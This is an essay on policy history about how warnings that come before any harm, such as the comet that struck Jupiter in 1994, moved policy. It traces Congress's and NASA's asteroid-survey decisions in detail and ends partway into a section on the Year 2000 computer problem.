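# Warnings That Moved Policy Before Any Disaster

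## What a focusing event is, and how one can come before the harm

A focusing event is a sudden, rare event that draws the attention of officials and the public to a danger at the same time. Political scientists use the term mostly for disasters. After a tanker runs aground or a hurricane floods a city, people ask why nobody prevented it, and a legislature that had not acted on the subject for years passes a law. Governments commonly respond to disasters this way, and *Getting Ready for Disaster*, Meg Murphy's article about the political scientist Rob DeLeo, notes that they spend far more on relief than on preparedness across public health, emerging technology and disaster policy.

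Occasionally a focusing event moves policy on a danger before that danger has done large-scale harm to the society that acts. Such an event is called an anticipatory focusing event. The usual candidates are the comet that struck Jupiter in 1994 and turned attention to asteroids, the Year 2000 computer problem, and the H5N1 bird flu that preceded the pandemic plans of 2005. Whether any of them qualifies depends on how events move policy in general.

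### Streams, windows and entrepreneurs

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why some issues reach the point of decision in Washington while others do not. He interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy, and concluded that three processes, which he called streams, run largely independently of one another. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem stream as the conditions that compete for policymakers' attention, the policy stream as the proposed solutions, and the politics stream as the partisan make-up of government, the wishes of interest groups and the national mood as elected officials read it.

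Change becomes likely in a policy window, a short period when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in an overview of research on Kingdon's framework, stress that this window is often fleeting. Someone also has to connect the problem, solution and politics while it is open. Kingdon calls this person a policy entrepreneur, who has a solution ready and pushes it when the window opens.

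The solution is often older than the event that prompts lawmakers to adopt it. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Thomas Birkland, the main theorist of focusing events, points out in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) that many of the act's provisions, perhaps most, had been on the wish list of the American political right for years.

Officials learn of problems in several ways. Indicators are statistics that track a condition, such as the unemployment rate or a count of disease cases. Feedback is what officials learn from running existing programmes. Kingdon thought that both often need a push from a focusing event to get officials' attention. He used the term loosely, to mean a crisis or disaster, a symbol that suddenly catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came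 to stand for the rising cost of medicine.

Kingdon observed that a disaster can serve as a warning of a worse one to come. He also observed that a focusing event works only when it reinforces a concern people already hold in a vaguer form, or when it happens close in time to a similar event. People may dismiss one plane crash as a fluke but see a trend if there are two in a few months.

### How attention rises and fades

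Windows close because attention moves on. In the classic account, *Up and Down with Ecology*, Anthony Downs (1972) divides this "issue-attention cycle" into five stages. In the first, the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and worries some experts, but the public pays little attention. In the second, alarmed discovery, a dramatic series of events, such as the American urban riots of 1965 to 1967, makes people aware of the problem. They are alarmed, but also euphorically confident that society can fix it soon. In the third, they realise how much money a solution would take and what sacrifices it would require from large groups who benefit from things as they are. In the fourth, interest declines as some people lose heart, others feel threatened and avoid thinking about the subject, and others grow bored. By this time another issue is usually entering its own stage of discovery. The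 last, post-problem stage is a long period of low attention with occasional revivals of interest.

In Downs's view, however, the agencies and programmes that governments create during the alarm almost always survive it and often continue to have some effect. A problem that has been through the cycle therefore gets more attention and effort on average than one the public never discovered. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested Downs's idea on the organisation of government and found that organisational activity peaks either at the height of public concern or immediately afterwards, which fits the theory.

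Downs expected only some problems to go through the cycle. These tend to hurt a minority, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and lack lasting excitement. He had social problems such as poverty and bad public transport in mind, so applying this to future dangers stretches the theory a little. But a danger that has yet to do harm is an extreme case of the first trait, since nobody is suffering from it. It also stops being exciting once the first vivid pictures have gone, so one would expect alarm about it to fade fast.

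Both sides of a policy fight seem to understand this. According to Birkland, those who want change hurry to attach their proposal to the event while alarm is high, and those who oppose it try to slow the debate until the public has begun to consider what it would have to give up. Delay does not always work. The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska broke a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

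### Birkland's definition

Kingdon's focusing event was too vague to measure. Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, tightened it, and in later work proposed to drop Kingdon's symbols and personal experiences altogether, because neither happens at a definable time and place. What Birkland defined was a *potential* focusing event. Nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will command, so a researcher has to look at its effects afterwards, and Birkland generally looked at the two years that followed. The definition, which DeLeo and colleagues reproduce in full, has these parts:

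- The event is "sudden, relatively rare". Suddenness brings on Downs's alarmed discovery all at once. It also helps officials to treat the event as bad luck and not as their own failure.
- It is one that people can reasonably describe as harmful "or revealing the possibility of future harms".
- The harms, actual or potential, "are or could be concentrated" on a definable area or community of interest, such as a stretch of coast or the people who fly.
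- Policymakers and the public learn of it "virtually simultaneously", which leaves an agency or an industry little time to settle the matter quietly.

Birkland's wording thus allows in two places for harm that has not happened. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an overview of the concept, also states that focusing events can reveal potential future harms as well as current ones. In principle, a warning that hurts nobody therefore qualifies as a focusing event.

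In practice, nearly all the research is about events that did harm. *After Disaster* covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and later studies using the idea cover floods, wildfires and attacks on aviation. Part of the reason is that Birkland, in studying which features of an event draw more attention to it, measured its size by figures such as deaths and the value of property damage. An event that kills nobody and damages nothing scores zero on that scale, however much it frightened people. Harmful events are also easier to find because they leave records, whereas a warning that everyone ignored may leave almost none. The shortage of harmless events in the literature is therefore poor evidence that they seldom change policy.

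Birkland's conditions also do not sort events perfectly. DeLeo and colleagues checked COVID-19 against them from the standpoint of the United States. The pandemic was rare but not sudden, it was global rather than confined to one area, and American officials knew of it before the public did. Only the condition about harm was fully met, yet the pandemic dominated the agenda of Congress from March 2020. The conditions look more like features that usually help an event draw attention than like strict requirements.

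### Acting on a projection

Most of the work on policy that precedes harm is DeLeo's. DeLeo (2010), in *Anticipatory‐Conjectural Policy Problems*, began by observing that hardly anyone describes American policymaking as proactive, and used avian influenza as a case study. A later book, *Anticipatory Policymaking*, distinguishes more generally between traditional policy problems, which people recognize by harm already occurring, and anticipatory ones, which people project for the future and worry about now because they could be catastrophic. DeLeo's examples of anticipatory problems are pandemic influenza, nanotechnology and global warming.

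In Murphy's account, DeLeo finds focusing events of little use here, calling them reactive, and places his hopes in indicators. A count of cases and deaths lets experts see a trend, project it forward and say what officials should prepare for. A forecast based on such a count can then bring the problem to the attention of people with the power to act, as a disaster does in Kingdon's scheme. But DeLeo holds that indicators get attention only if someone succeeds in defining them as the sign of an emerging crisis, against rivals who interpret the same figures differently or would prefer to keep the subject off the agenda.

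Some statistical evidence supports the claim. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of emerging diseases in the Congressional Record for each quarter from 1995 to 2020 and related the counts to the number of human cases of each disease worldwide. A rise of one standard deviation in H5N1 cases, roughly eight people, went with about a third more mentions. For SARS, a coronavirus that killed more than 770 people between 2002 and 2004, a rise of one standard deviation was roughly 685 people and went with only 16% more mentions.

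Eight cases of a disease, most of them on another continent, do little harm to the United States, so members of Congress were presumably responding to what those cases might lead to. But the result measures talk, not legislation. The same analysis found no clear effect of H5N1 cases on coverage in the *New York Times*. The correlation also doesn't rule out that something else put pandemics on the agenda in the same months.

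How quickly cases mount also matters. When they mount over several years, officials have time to write plans. When they mount within weeks, as in the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the figures reach the agenda much as an earthquake would, and most of the effort goes into the response. For this reason, DeLeo and colleagues treat indicators and events as two ends of a continuum. They add that during COVID-19, attention seemed to gather around milestones, such as the hundred-thousandth death, more than around the daily count. People responded to these milestones as events even though nothing physical happens at a round number.

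### What makes a focusing event anticipatory

DeLeo sees focusing events as reactive, while Birkland's definition allows for future harm, so the two do not quite agree. An anticipatory focusing event combines the identifiable moment shared by officials and the public that Birkland looks for with the feature of DeLeo's anticipatory problem that the serious harm has not yet happened.

A policy counts as anticipatory, rather than as a response to disaster, only if the society that adopts it has not yet suffered the danger on a large scale. Every safety law is meant to prevent future harm, including the Oil Pollution Act, which Congress wrote with the next spill in mind. But the Act was not anticipatory in this sense, because a great deal of oil had already reached the Alaskan shore.

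A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but, by chance or a small margin, did not, as when two airliners pass within metres of each other. A near miss that changes policy is also an anticipatory focusing event, but many have no effect on policy. An event can also alarm people into action without having come close to harming them. The comet that hit Jupiter in 1994, for example, was never going to hit the Earth.

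A slow indicator has no such moment. A rising curve may persuade officials over ten years, but there is no single day when everybody notices it. The boundary is blurred, though, and as the milestones of COVID-19 suggest, an indicator can become an event if it jumps or passes a number that people find meaningful.

The hardest case to classify is a disaster that happened to someone else. After the tsunami and nuclear accident at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011, Americans and Europeans reopened their own debates about nuclear power, and different countries drew different conclusions. Under a strict reading of the definition, a country that tightened its rules after Fukushima acted before the harm, but it had film of a full-scale disaster and an accident to investigate. Such cases are weak evidence that governments will act when nobody anywhere has suffered much, and are better kept separate.

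What remains are four kinds of signal. None of them fits Birkland's definition perfectly.

| Signal | What people learn from it | Example | Where it strains the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant demonstration | The danger is physically real, since it has struck somewhere harmlessly far away | The comet that hit Jupiter | No particular place or group on Earth stands out as the likely victim |
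| Known deadline | Harm will come on a certain date unless people act | The Year 2000 computer problem | A date in the calendar is not sudden |
| Precursor | The danger has appeared in a small or distant form | Human cases of H5N1 bird flu | Cases build up gradually, as an indicator does |
| Capability demonstration | A technology or an adversary can do something dangerous | A staged attack on a test system | Somebody may have planned it |

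The known deadline is probably the worst fit, because specialists can see it coming for years. It belongs in the table because a fixed date focuses attention as an event would, by giving everyone the same moment to prepare for and removing the option to wait and see.

Capability demonstrations raise a different difficulty. Birkland reserves the term "focusing event" for events outside the main actors' control, which excludes anything they plan to gain an advantage, such as a protest rally. A demonstration staged to change policy resembles the rally, and an audience that distrusts the organiser has a reason to discount it.

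### Three questions, and a first case

A warning followed by a new policy proves little by itself, so three questions apply to every case. The first is whether the signal caused the policy. This depends on whether the policy was already on its way, whether officials acted on the signal or merely cited it, and whether the measures match what the signal revealed. Policy entrepreneurs nearly always have an older proposal, so its existence doesn't rule out the signal as a cause unless the proposal would have gone through at that time anyway. The second question is whether harm was really absent. If there was little-noticed damage, or damage to people whom officials overlooked, the case would count as an ordinary disaster. The third is whether the preparation lasted. Downs gives reason to look for the staff, money and legal duties that remain after interest has gone.

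A policy that lasts does not necessarily work. As DeLeo told Murphy, nobody could test the bird-flu plans in an outbreak, because none came.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows how the questions apply. On 28 March 1979, the pumps sending water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down as designed, and a valve opened to relieve the pressure. The valve then stuck open, but the control room instruments indicated that it had closed, so the operators did not realise that coolant was escaping. They cut back the emergency cooling water because a second reading misled them, and part of the core melted.

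The Three Mile Island accident released very little radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that oversees American reactors, reports in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the roughly two million people around the plant received on average about 1 millirem above the natural background. A chest X-ray delivers about 6 millirem. Investigators found no detectable effect on anyone's health. Even so, the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* calls the accident the event with the greatest impact on nuclear regulation in history.

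The evidence is mixed on whether Three Mile Island caused the changes in nuclear policy. Several of the new rules closely match what went wrong in the accident. A valve had stuck and the operators had misread their instruments, and the NRC went on to demand more reliable relief valves, better instrumentation and a thorough revision of operator training. Those demands probably would not have come when they did without the accident. But the broader turn against nuclear power seems to have begun earlier. Birkland cites the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who found that the closed circle of officials and legislators that promoted the industry had collapsed by 1974, five years before the accident. The NRC had also begun stationing inspectors at plants in 1977, though the practice expanded after 1979.

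An event's apparent effect also depends on which institution you examine. Birkland concluded in *After Disaster* that Three Mile Island, with its intangible effects and already polarised politics, had less concrete results than the Exxon Valdez. That seems at odds with the NRC's superlative, but Birkland was studying how events change political agendas, including that of Congress, while the NRC was describing its own rulebook. The NRC is also praising reforms that it carried out itself.

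The radiation from Three Mile Island was negligible, but the accident destroyed a reactor, frightened people for miles around and left a clean-up that took until 1993. It is best classed as an expensive near miss. When an event causes no visible injuries, people can interpret it as a success as easily as a failure. Oil companies' representatives appeared before Congress less often after the Exxon Valdez spill than before it, whereas the nuclear industry was much more willing to discuss its accident there. Birkland recounts that the industry's spokesmen presented Three Mile Island as a success because layers of backup systems had done their job.

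The changes lasted. Plants must notify the NRC immediately of significant events, and its operations centre is staffed around the clock. At least two inspectors live near each plant. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after the accident to police itself, still operates. More than four decades later, the plants still rehearse their emergency plans several times a year.

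## The comet that hit Jupiter and the search for dangerous asteroids

Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9, which broke apart and crashed into Jupiter in July 1994, did no damage on Earth, so it is a purer case of a warning without harm than Three Mile Island, where the accident destroyed a reactor. In the popular account, people saw what a comet could do to a planet, and Congress responded by ordering NASA, the American space agency, to find the asteroids that might hit Earth. In an article for World Asteroid Day, NASA wrote that people learned from the comet "the importance of looking out for potential impacts". Three NASA officials, Landis, Johnson and Fast, are more cautious in *NASA’s Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, crediting the comet with "significant impetus" that eventually led to the agency's search programme.

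Scientists had been discussing a search for dangerous asteroids since 1981. NASA set up its programme in 1998, four years after the comet hit Jupiter.

### The campaign before the comet

A search is useful because orbits are predictable. Once astronomers have tracked an asteroid for long enough, they can calculate its path decades ahead and say whether it will hit the Earth. The danger therefore comes mostly from asteroids that nobody has found. If a search finds most of them and none is on course for the Earth, the remaining risk is much smaller. If one is on course, there may be decades to deflect it.

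Chapman (1998), in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, estimates that an object more than a mile across hits the Earth every few hundred thousand years, or about a one in several thousand chance in one lifetime. The dust from such an impact could dim the sunlight for months, ruin harvests everywhere and kill a large part of humanity. If an event with a one in 5,000 chance would kill a quarter of all people, for example, each person has a one in 20,000 chance of dying that way. The astronomers Clark Chapman and David Morrison published that same figure for Americans in 1994, and it equalled their figure for dying in an airliner crash. Unlike deaths in air crashes, though, nearly all of these deaths would come at once, and probably not during the term of anyone now in office.

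NASA took up the subject in July 1981 at a workshop in Snowmass, Colorado, led by the planetary scientist Eugene Shoemaker. A year earlier, Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues had argued that an asteroid six miles wide had wiped out the dinosaurs, but Chapman, who was at Snowmass, knows of no evidence that their work prompted the meeting. The participants compared impacts with other natural disasters, discussed a telescope to search for asteroids and considered using nuclear explosives against one headed for Earth. They drafted a 90-page report, which was never published. Some people suspected that NASA had balked at the nuclear explosives. Chapman later interviewed Shoemaker, other members and the NASA official in charge, and concluded that Shoemaker had taken on too much work and never finished the report.

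The public first heard of the danger in 1989, partly through a mistake. After a small asteroid, later named Asclepius, passed the Earth, NASA called this a near miss in a press release and said the asteroid would have struck if it had arrived six hours earlier. The story made headlines around the world. But the two orbits do not quite cross, so a change in timing alone would not have caused a collision, and many asteroids come much closer without anyone noticing.

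In June of that year Morrison briefed about 25 congressional staffers. One of them was Terry Dawson, who worked for the House science committee and for George Brown, a California Democrat who chaired it in the early 1990s. Brown had a degree in physics and often described himself as a scientist, which was rare in Congress. He and Dawson became the policy entrepreneurs on asteroid impacts. After lobbying by the professional society of American aerospace engineers, Dawson added a passage to the committee's September 1990 text on NASA's 1991 authorisation bill. In it, the committee acknowledged that a large impact was extremely unlikely, called preparing for one "only prudent", and directed NASA to hold two workshops, one on finding asteroids and one on deflecting them.

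The House committee acted nearly four years before the comet struck. If any event prompted it, it was the flyby of the asteroid Asclepius, which the press release exaggerated by calling it a near miss. But the flyby is only loosely connected to the committee's action. Chapman gives at least as much weight to *Cosmic Catastrophes*, the popular book he published with Morrison in 1989, though he may favor it because he co-wrote it.

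Morrison chaired the first workshop, and its 1992 report proposed a "Spaceguard Survey", a name taken from a novel by Arthur C. Clarke. *History and Current Programs*, a chapter of that report, put the worldwide search effort at fewer than a dozen full-time workers. The committee wanted six 2.5-metre telescopes, which would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. In 25 years they would find 90% of the Earth-crossing asteroids larger than 1 kilometre. The committee estimated that the survey would cover only about three-quarters of the dangerous objects, because some comets arrive from the outer solar system for the first time and are much harder to find in advance.

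The second workshop, held at Los Alamos National Laboratory in early 1992, did the cause a lot of harm. Prominent participants included the physicists Edward Teller and Lowell Wood, who championed the Strategic Defense Initiative, the "Star Wars" programme to shoot down Soviet missiles. Many speakers wanted to use that technology against small asteroids, although the astronomers there tried to explain that small ones burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere. Others proposed using antimatter. The organisers kept reporters out, which made the reporters more suspicious. With the Cold War just over, it was easy to conclude that weapons designers were looking for work. The *Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!"

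Critics suspected the astronomers, too, of wanting money for their telescopes. Columnists had already made fun of Vice President Dan Quayle for raising the subject in a speech. Chapman calls this ridicule the "giggle factor". It is a particular problem for a danger that has never hurt anyone, because people aren't embarrassed to laugh when there are no victims.

NASA was reluctant to support the asteroid search. In spring 1993 it gave Congress short, watered-down reports on the two workshops, printed as few copies as it could and issued no press release. Wesley Huntress, the official responsible for space science, saw the search as a competitor to the basic research he favoured. NASA had reportedly set aside $1.5 million in 1992 to improve searches, but less than $500,000 remained when it awarded the money a year later.

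Brown acknowledged the political difficulty when he opened a hearing in March 1993, telling colleagues, "None of our friends, relatives, or constituents have ever been killed by an asteroid." Morrison (2002), in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, recalled that hardly anyone outside Brown's committee supported doing anything at the time. In Kingdon's terms, there was a costed solution and people to push it, but few others accepted that there was a problem.

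### July 1994

Eugene and Carolyn Shoemaker and David Levy discovered the comet in March 1993. Jupiter's gravity had already pulled it into pieces, some of them more than half a mile wide, and calculations showed they would fall into the planet in July 1994. The Shoemakers said they received no NASA funding in the year of the discovery. Birkland's definition requires an event to be sudden, and the impacts were not, because they were predicted well in advance. But the long notice allowed observatories all over the world to have their instruments pointed at Jupiter when the first fragment struck.

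The impacts lasted about a week. They released energy equivalent to millions of megatons of TNT and left black marks in Jupiter's atmosphere, some as large as the Earth. Amateurs could see the marks through small telescopes. Other people followed the impacts on the World Wide Web, which was new to most of them and carried pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope and the South Pole.

Until then, the case for worrying about impacts had rested on craters, a layer of iridium in old rock and some statistics. People could accept this evidence and still feel that impacts belonged to the age of the dinosaurs. The comet showed that they still happen, and it left marks so large that nobody needed an explanation to imagine the same thing happening to the Earth. It made the danger vivid but gave little reason to think the Earth was in more danger than before. Scientists had had a sound estimate of the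 Earth's risk since about 1990, and objects strike Jupiter at least a thousand times more often than they strike the Earth.

It is hard to say how much the comet changed public opinion. Early in 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic, who studies how people perceive risk, found that only a quarter of the public had heard of the impact hazard. Chapman believes that the comet made people see the hazard as a real possibility rather than a curiosity. That is plausible, but he is giving his impression without measurements to support it.

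The political response is better documented. Before the last fragment fell, the House science committee asked NASA to identify and catalogue within ten years, "to the extent practicable", every comet and asteroid larger than 1 kilometre whose orbit crosses the Earth's. It also asked for a plan. The request went well beyond the committee's 1990 text, which had asked only for workshops, but it used the same 1-kilometre threshold as the 1992 Spaceguard report. Brown and Dawson seem to have had their request nearly ready and to have taken advantage of the attention on Jupiter that week.

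This request is presumably the order from Congress in the popular account. But *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown* (Morrison, 1999) describes it as an amendment to the House version of NASA's authorisation bill, which is not a law. NASA did comply with the part about a plan. In August it announced an eight-member committee under Shoemaker, which was to report by 1 February 1995.

Shoemaker was late again, partly because the comet named after him had brought him so many commitments, and the report took nearly a year. By the time NASA passed it to Congress in August 1995, public fascination had faded, the Republicans had won the House, Brown had lost the chair, and Dawson had gone. Chapman saw no real difference between the parties on asteroids, so the election probably mattered because it removed the people who cared about asteroids.

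The plan was modest. NASA's *The Near-Earth Objects Survey Workgroup Report*, usually called the Shoemaker report, relied on electronic light detectors that Air Force-sponsored research had greatly improved. Two dedicated telescopes of about 2 metres and one or two smaller existing ones could carry out most of the survey with these detectors. The survey would find 60 to 70% of the large objects in ten years and 90% in fifteen. It would cost $24 million over the first five years and about $3.5 million a year after that. Chapman's history gives the total as about $60 million for ten years, but the report's figures add up to that only over fifteen.

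At the time, astronomers had found about 7% of an estimated 2,000 near-Earth objects of this size. The committee warned that if NASA kept spending about $1 million a year, it would find a quarter of them in ten years and would not reach 90% until around the middle of the 21st century.

NASA advised Congress not to start the survey, citing pressure on its budget, and Congress held no hearing on the report. The survey would have cost $4 or $5 million a year, which was little for an agency that builds spacecraft. But money for asteroid searches came from a programme of planetary astronomy grants worth only about $10 million a year, and the survey would have taken more than 40% of it. Other astronomers who depended on these grants already complained that hunting for hazards was not basic research. The survey would have benefited everyone on Earth, but NASA heard from the few dozen specialists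 whose livelihoods depended on the grants.

### What happened in 1998

The revival began inside NASA in 1997. Two bright comets, Hyakutake and Hale-Bopp, had just passed through the inner solar system, and the agency was reconsidering its basic goals under administrator Dan Goldin. At a meeting that May, managers and advisers added "Destiny" to a list of themes that already included "Origins". Impacts were among the main topics the new theme might cover. NASA then added to its strategic plan for space science the goal of finding 90% of the dangerous asteroids larger than 1 kilometre within ten years, though the goal came with almost no new money.

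At about the same time, NASA checked whether its existing searches could reach such a goal. Carl Pilcher, its science director for the solar system, later told Congress that the searches were finding new objects at barely 10% of the necessary rate. *Asteroids* (Cherry, 1998) reproduces his statement and a memo on the hearing. Pilcher called a meeting of experts for 17 March 1998 to decide what to do.

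Six days before that meeting, an astronomer announced that a mile-wide asteroid called 1997 XF11 might hit the Earth in 2028, and newspapers around the world put the story on their front pages. Other astronomers withdrew the alarm the next day, and the press reported that newly found data, from old photographs of the asteroid, had ruled out a collision. But as Chapman (1998) explained to Congress in *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, observations that had been on the internet for two and a half months were already enough to show that the asteroid was safe. The few people paid to study such data, most of them part-time, had not yet analyzed them.

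The false alarm could easily have set back the search for dangerous asteroids, because it undercut confidence in astronomers, which was already low after the Los Alamos affair. Chapman managed to present it as an argument for more funding, since a properly staffed survey would have checked its calculations before anyone told the press. It also helped that the error had cost the public nothing, as nobody had evacuated a city or built a rocket in response.

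Two Hollywood films added to the publicity. *Deep Impact*, about a comet, opened in May 1998, and *Armageddon*, about an asteroid the size of Texas, followed in July. The House space subcommittee hastily arranged a hearing for 21 May. Dana Rohrabacher, the Republican chairman, complained that NASA could easily find $50 million for a satellite the vice president wanted but not a few million to look for asteroids. Ralph Hall, a Texas Democrat, asked whether a calamity had to happen before anyone took something seriously. Chapman told the subcommittee that very little, if anything, had come of the two studies Congress had requested, and suggested that *Deep Impact* had already earned more at the box office than the whole survey would cost.

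Pilcher announced that NASA had doubled its spending to more than $3 million that year and would keep it at least that high. He also said NASA was committed to the 90% goal. In July NASA announced an office for near-Earth objects at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. By 2002 the searches cost NASA about $4 million a year, according to Spaceflight Now's *Panel*.

| Period | NASA's yearly spending on searches | Source |
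|---|---|---|
| 1995, a year after the comet | About $1 million | Shoemaker report |
| Just before the 1998 increase | $1 million to $1.5 million | Pilcher, in Cherry |
| 1998 | More than $3 million | Pilcher, in Cherry |
| 2002 | About $4 million | Spaceflight Now |

Spending hardly changed for almost four years after the comet. It rose in 1998, the year of the false alarm and the films, but they were not the only cause, since the strategic goal and the study of the searches both came before March. Pilcher had an obvious motive for telling an angry subcommittee that NASA had begun to act on its own, but Chapman, a critic of the agency, also dates the goal and the plans for the March meeting to before the alarm. The publicity probably made it harder for NASA to adopt a goal and then leave it unfunded, as it had been doing.

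### How much the comet caused

The comet clearly determined at least the timing of the July 1994 request, which came during the impacts. Within a year, the Shoemaker committee wrote that the request reflected the public's interest in the impacts. Chapman goes further and suspects that the whole subject might have languished without the comet. His judgement deserves some respect because he knew the campaign from the inside, but he was also a campaigner, and most of the surviving account of these years comes from campaigners.

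The comet's influence on the survey itself was less direct. It led to the Shoemaker report, which was probably the comet's main legacy in policy but went unused until 1998, when Congress measured NASA against it. Rohrabacher rebuked the agency for not spending what Shoemaker had recommended. In *Response to Congress for an NEO Action Plan* (1998), Chapman took the subcommittee's aim to be the goal of the Shoemaker report. Without a recent, inexpensive plan, the hearing might have ended in yet another study.

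There are good reasons not to credit the comet with more. The 1992 report already contained a plan, and Brown would presumably have kept asking for a survey without the impact. The measures also fit the older plan better than the event, since the survey was mainly a search for asteroids and could do little about comets arriving from the outer solar system. Nor did the impact stop Australia from closing its search programme in 1996, although the programme was valuable for its view of the southern sky and for tracking asteroids that others had discovered.

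Technology may have mattered as much as any event. The 1992 plan would have cost about $300 million over 25 years, but by 1998 NASA thought it could do the job for little more than $3 million a year by putting better cameras on old telescopes. The most productive search in the spring of 1998 was LINEAR, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory ran in New Mexico with a camera designed for the Air Force's satellite-tracking telescopes. It was discovering nearly twice as many potentially hazardous asteroids as all other searches combined, and NASA was still considering whether to support it. As such cameras spread, astronomers would have found many more asteroids even if no comet had hit Jupiter, and one of those discoveries would eventually have caused a scare like the one over 1997 XF11.

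Official accounts differ on the survey's origin. The charter for a 2002 House hearing, published by SpaceRef, traces it to the 1994 request, which supports the comet's role. Landis and colleagues date the directive from Congress to 1998. Both dates have a basis, because the House asked for a survey in 1994 and NASA paid for one in 1998. On balance, the comet advanced the survey, perhaps by several years, and made the subject respectable enough to withstand ridicule. But it did not produce a survey by itself, and the first attempt to turn the alarm into a programme failed within thirteen months.

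### What lasted

NASA's 1998 programme has lasted. It aimed to find 90% of the large asteroids by 2008 and, Landis and colleagues report, reached that goal at the end of 2010. The task proved smaller than expected. Astronomers had thought there were about 2,000 near-Earth asteroids larger than 1 kilometre, but by 2002 they had lowered the estimate to about 1,000, of which they had already found more than 600. NASA-funded searches have made more than 98% of all discoveries of near-Earth objects since the programme began.

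As the large asteroids became less of a worry, attention turned to smaller ones, which could destroy a city or a region. Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, told Congress in 2002 that extending the survey to them would be premature. Rohrabacher introduced a bill to do it anyway, named after George Brown, who had died in 1999. The House Committee on Science's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005) cited recent press reports of asteroids passing close to the Earth in its statement of the need for the law, but did not mention the comet impact on Jupiter eleven years earlier.

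The George E. Brown Jr. Act, passed in 2005 as part of NASA's authorisation law, finally made an asteroid survey a legal requirement. As quoted by SpaceRef, it directs NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across within 15 years. The House bill had proposed $20 million a year for the first two years, but eWeek reported in *No Funds Existing for Deadly Asteroid Discovery* that an interim study by the National Academy of Sciences had found the survey unfunded and unable to meet its deadline without more money.

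NASA missed the 2020 deadline. Universe Today puts the number of near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 metres at around 25,000, and astronomers have found fewer than half of them. Congress had set the harder target partly because the search for larger asteroids was going so well. But the small telescopes used in that search could not see enough of the fainter asteroids, so meeting the new target required money for new instruments as well as a law.

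Until 2013, impacts from space had harmed almost no one. The largest of the twentieth century, over the Tunguska river in Siberia in 1908, flattened a vast area of forest but killed a couple of people at most. On 15 February 2013, an asteroid about 20 metres across, which nobody had detected beforehand, exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The blast broke windows across the city and injured more than a thousand people, mostly with flying glass.

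In January 2016 NASA set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office, which tracks hazardous objects, issues warnings and coordinates American plans for an impact. Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg (2022) note in the introduction to *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*, NASA's official history of the subject, that this new responsibility followed Chelyabinsk. The office opened nearly three years after that event and may have owed little to it. But insofar as Chelyabinsk did prompt it, the office was a response to real injuries, though in another country and on a tiny scale compared with the danger NASA was preparing for. The survey of 1998 and the Act of 2005 have a better claim to be anticipatory, since both came before the injuries and broken windows at Chelyabinsk.

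A team of scientists had proposed a space telescope called NEOCam to look for asteroids, but NASA passed it over in a competition for scientific missions that opened in 2015. As in Huntress's day, NASA had chosen basic science over the search for asteroids. But the new office, whose purpose was defence, took over the telescope under the name NEO Surveyor.

Astronomers have also become better at handling alarms. In December 2024 one of the NASA-funded ATLAS telescopes, in Chile, discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid probably about 60 metres across. By mid-February 2025 the estimated chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 had risen to about 3%. Within days, further observations had brought it close to zero. Much the same had happened with 1997 XF11, but this time astronomers published each new estimate as it came in and rated the danger on a standard scale from 0 to 10, of the kind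 that Chapman had asked Congress for in 1998. The odds rose and fell because the measurements improved, as is normal, and nobody had to retract a mistake. But 2024 YR4 is well below the 140-metre limit, so a survey could meet the Act's requirements in full without finding the next asteroid of that size.

NEO Surveyor is now the main hope of meeting the target set in 2005. It will use infrared light to detect the heat of asteroids, including those too dark for ordinary telescopes. It will work from a point between the Earth and the Sun, where it can find objects whose orbits are hard to observe from the ground. *Startvorbereitung von NEO Surveyor*, a German account of the mission, gives the estimated cost as $1.2 billion, roughly twenty times the price of the survey NASA declined to start in 1995.

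On 26 October 2026, NASA (2026) reported that the spacecraft's sunshade was ready and development was continuing. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* gives September 2027 as the earliest launch date, and the agency has formally committed to June 2028. Landis and colleagues expect that the telescope and large ground-based observatories can complete the survey within a decade of launch. That would be in the late 2030s, more than forty years after the comet hit Jupiter and nearly twenty after the date in the Act.

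## The Year 2000 computer problem, a danger with a known date

Programmers in the 1990s knew that many computers would begin to confuse the year 2000 with 1900 at midnight on 31 December 1999. The search for large asteroids had been easier to put off because nobody could tell Congress when the next one would arrive. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, and the date passed with mostly minor trouble. People still disagree about whether the spending prevented a disaster or the danger was never that great.

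### The fault and its repair

Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year and treated every year as beginning with 19. To find someone's age, such a program subtracted the birth year from the current year. For a person born in 1965, it correctly calculated 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999, but in 2000 it calculated 00 − 65 = −65 instead of 35. A program that ignored the minus sign would give the person's age as 65, an error that was harder to notice because 65 is a believable age. Programs used similar calculations to check whether a credit card had expired or how much interest a customer owed. Programs that sorted records by date would also place those from 2000 before those from 1999, because 00 comes before 99.

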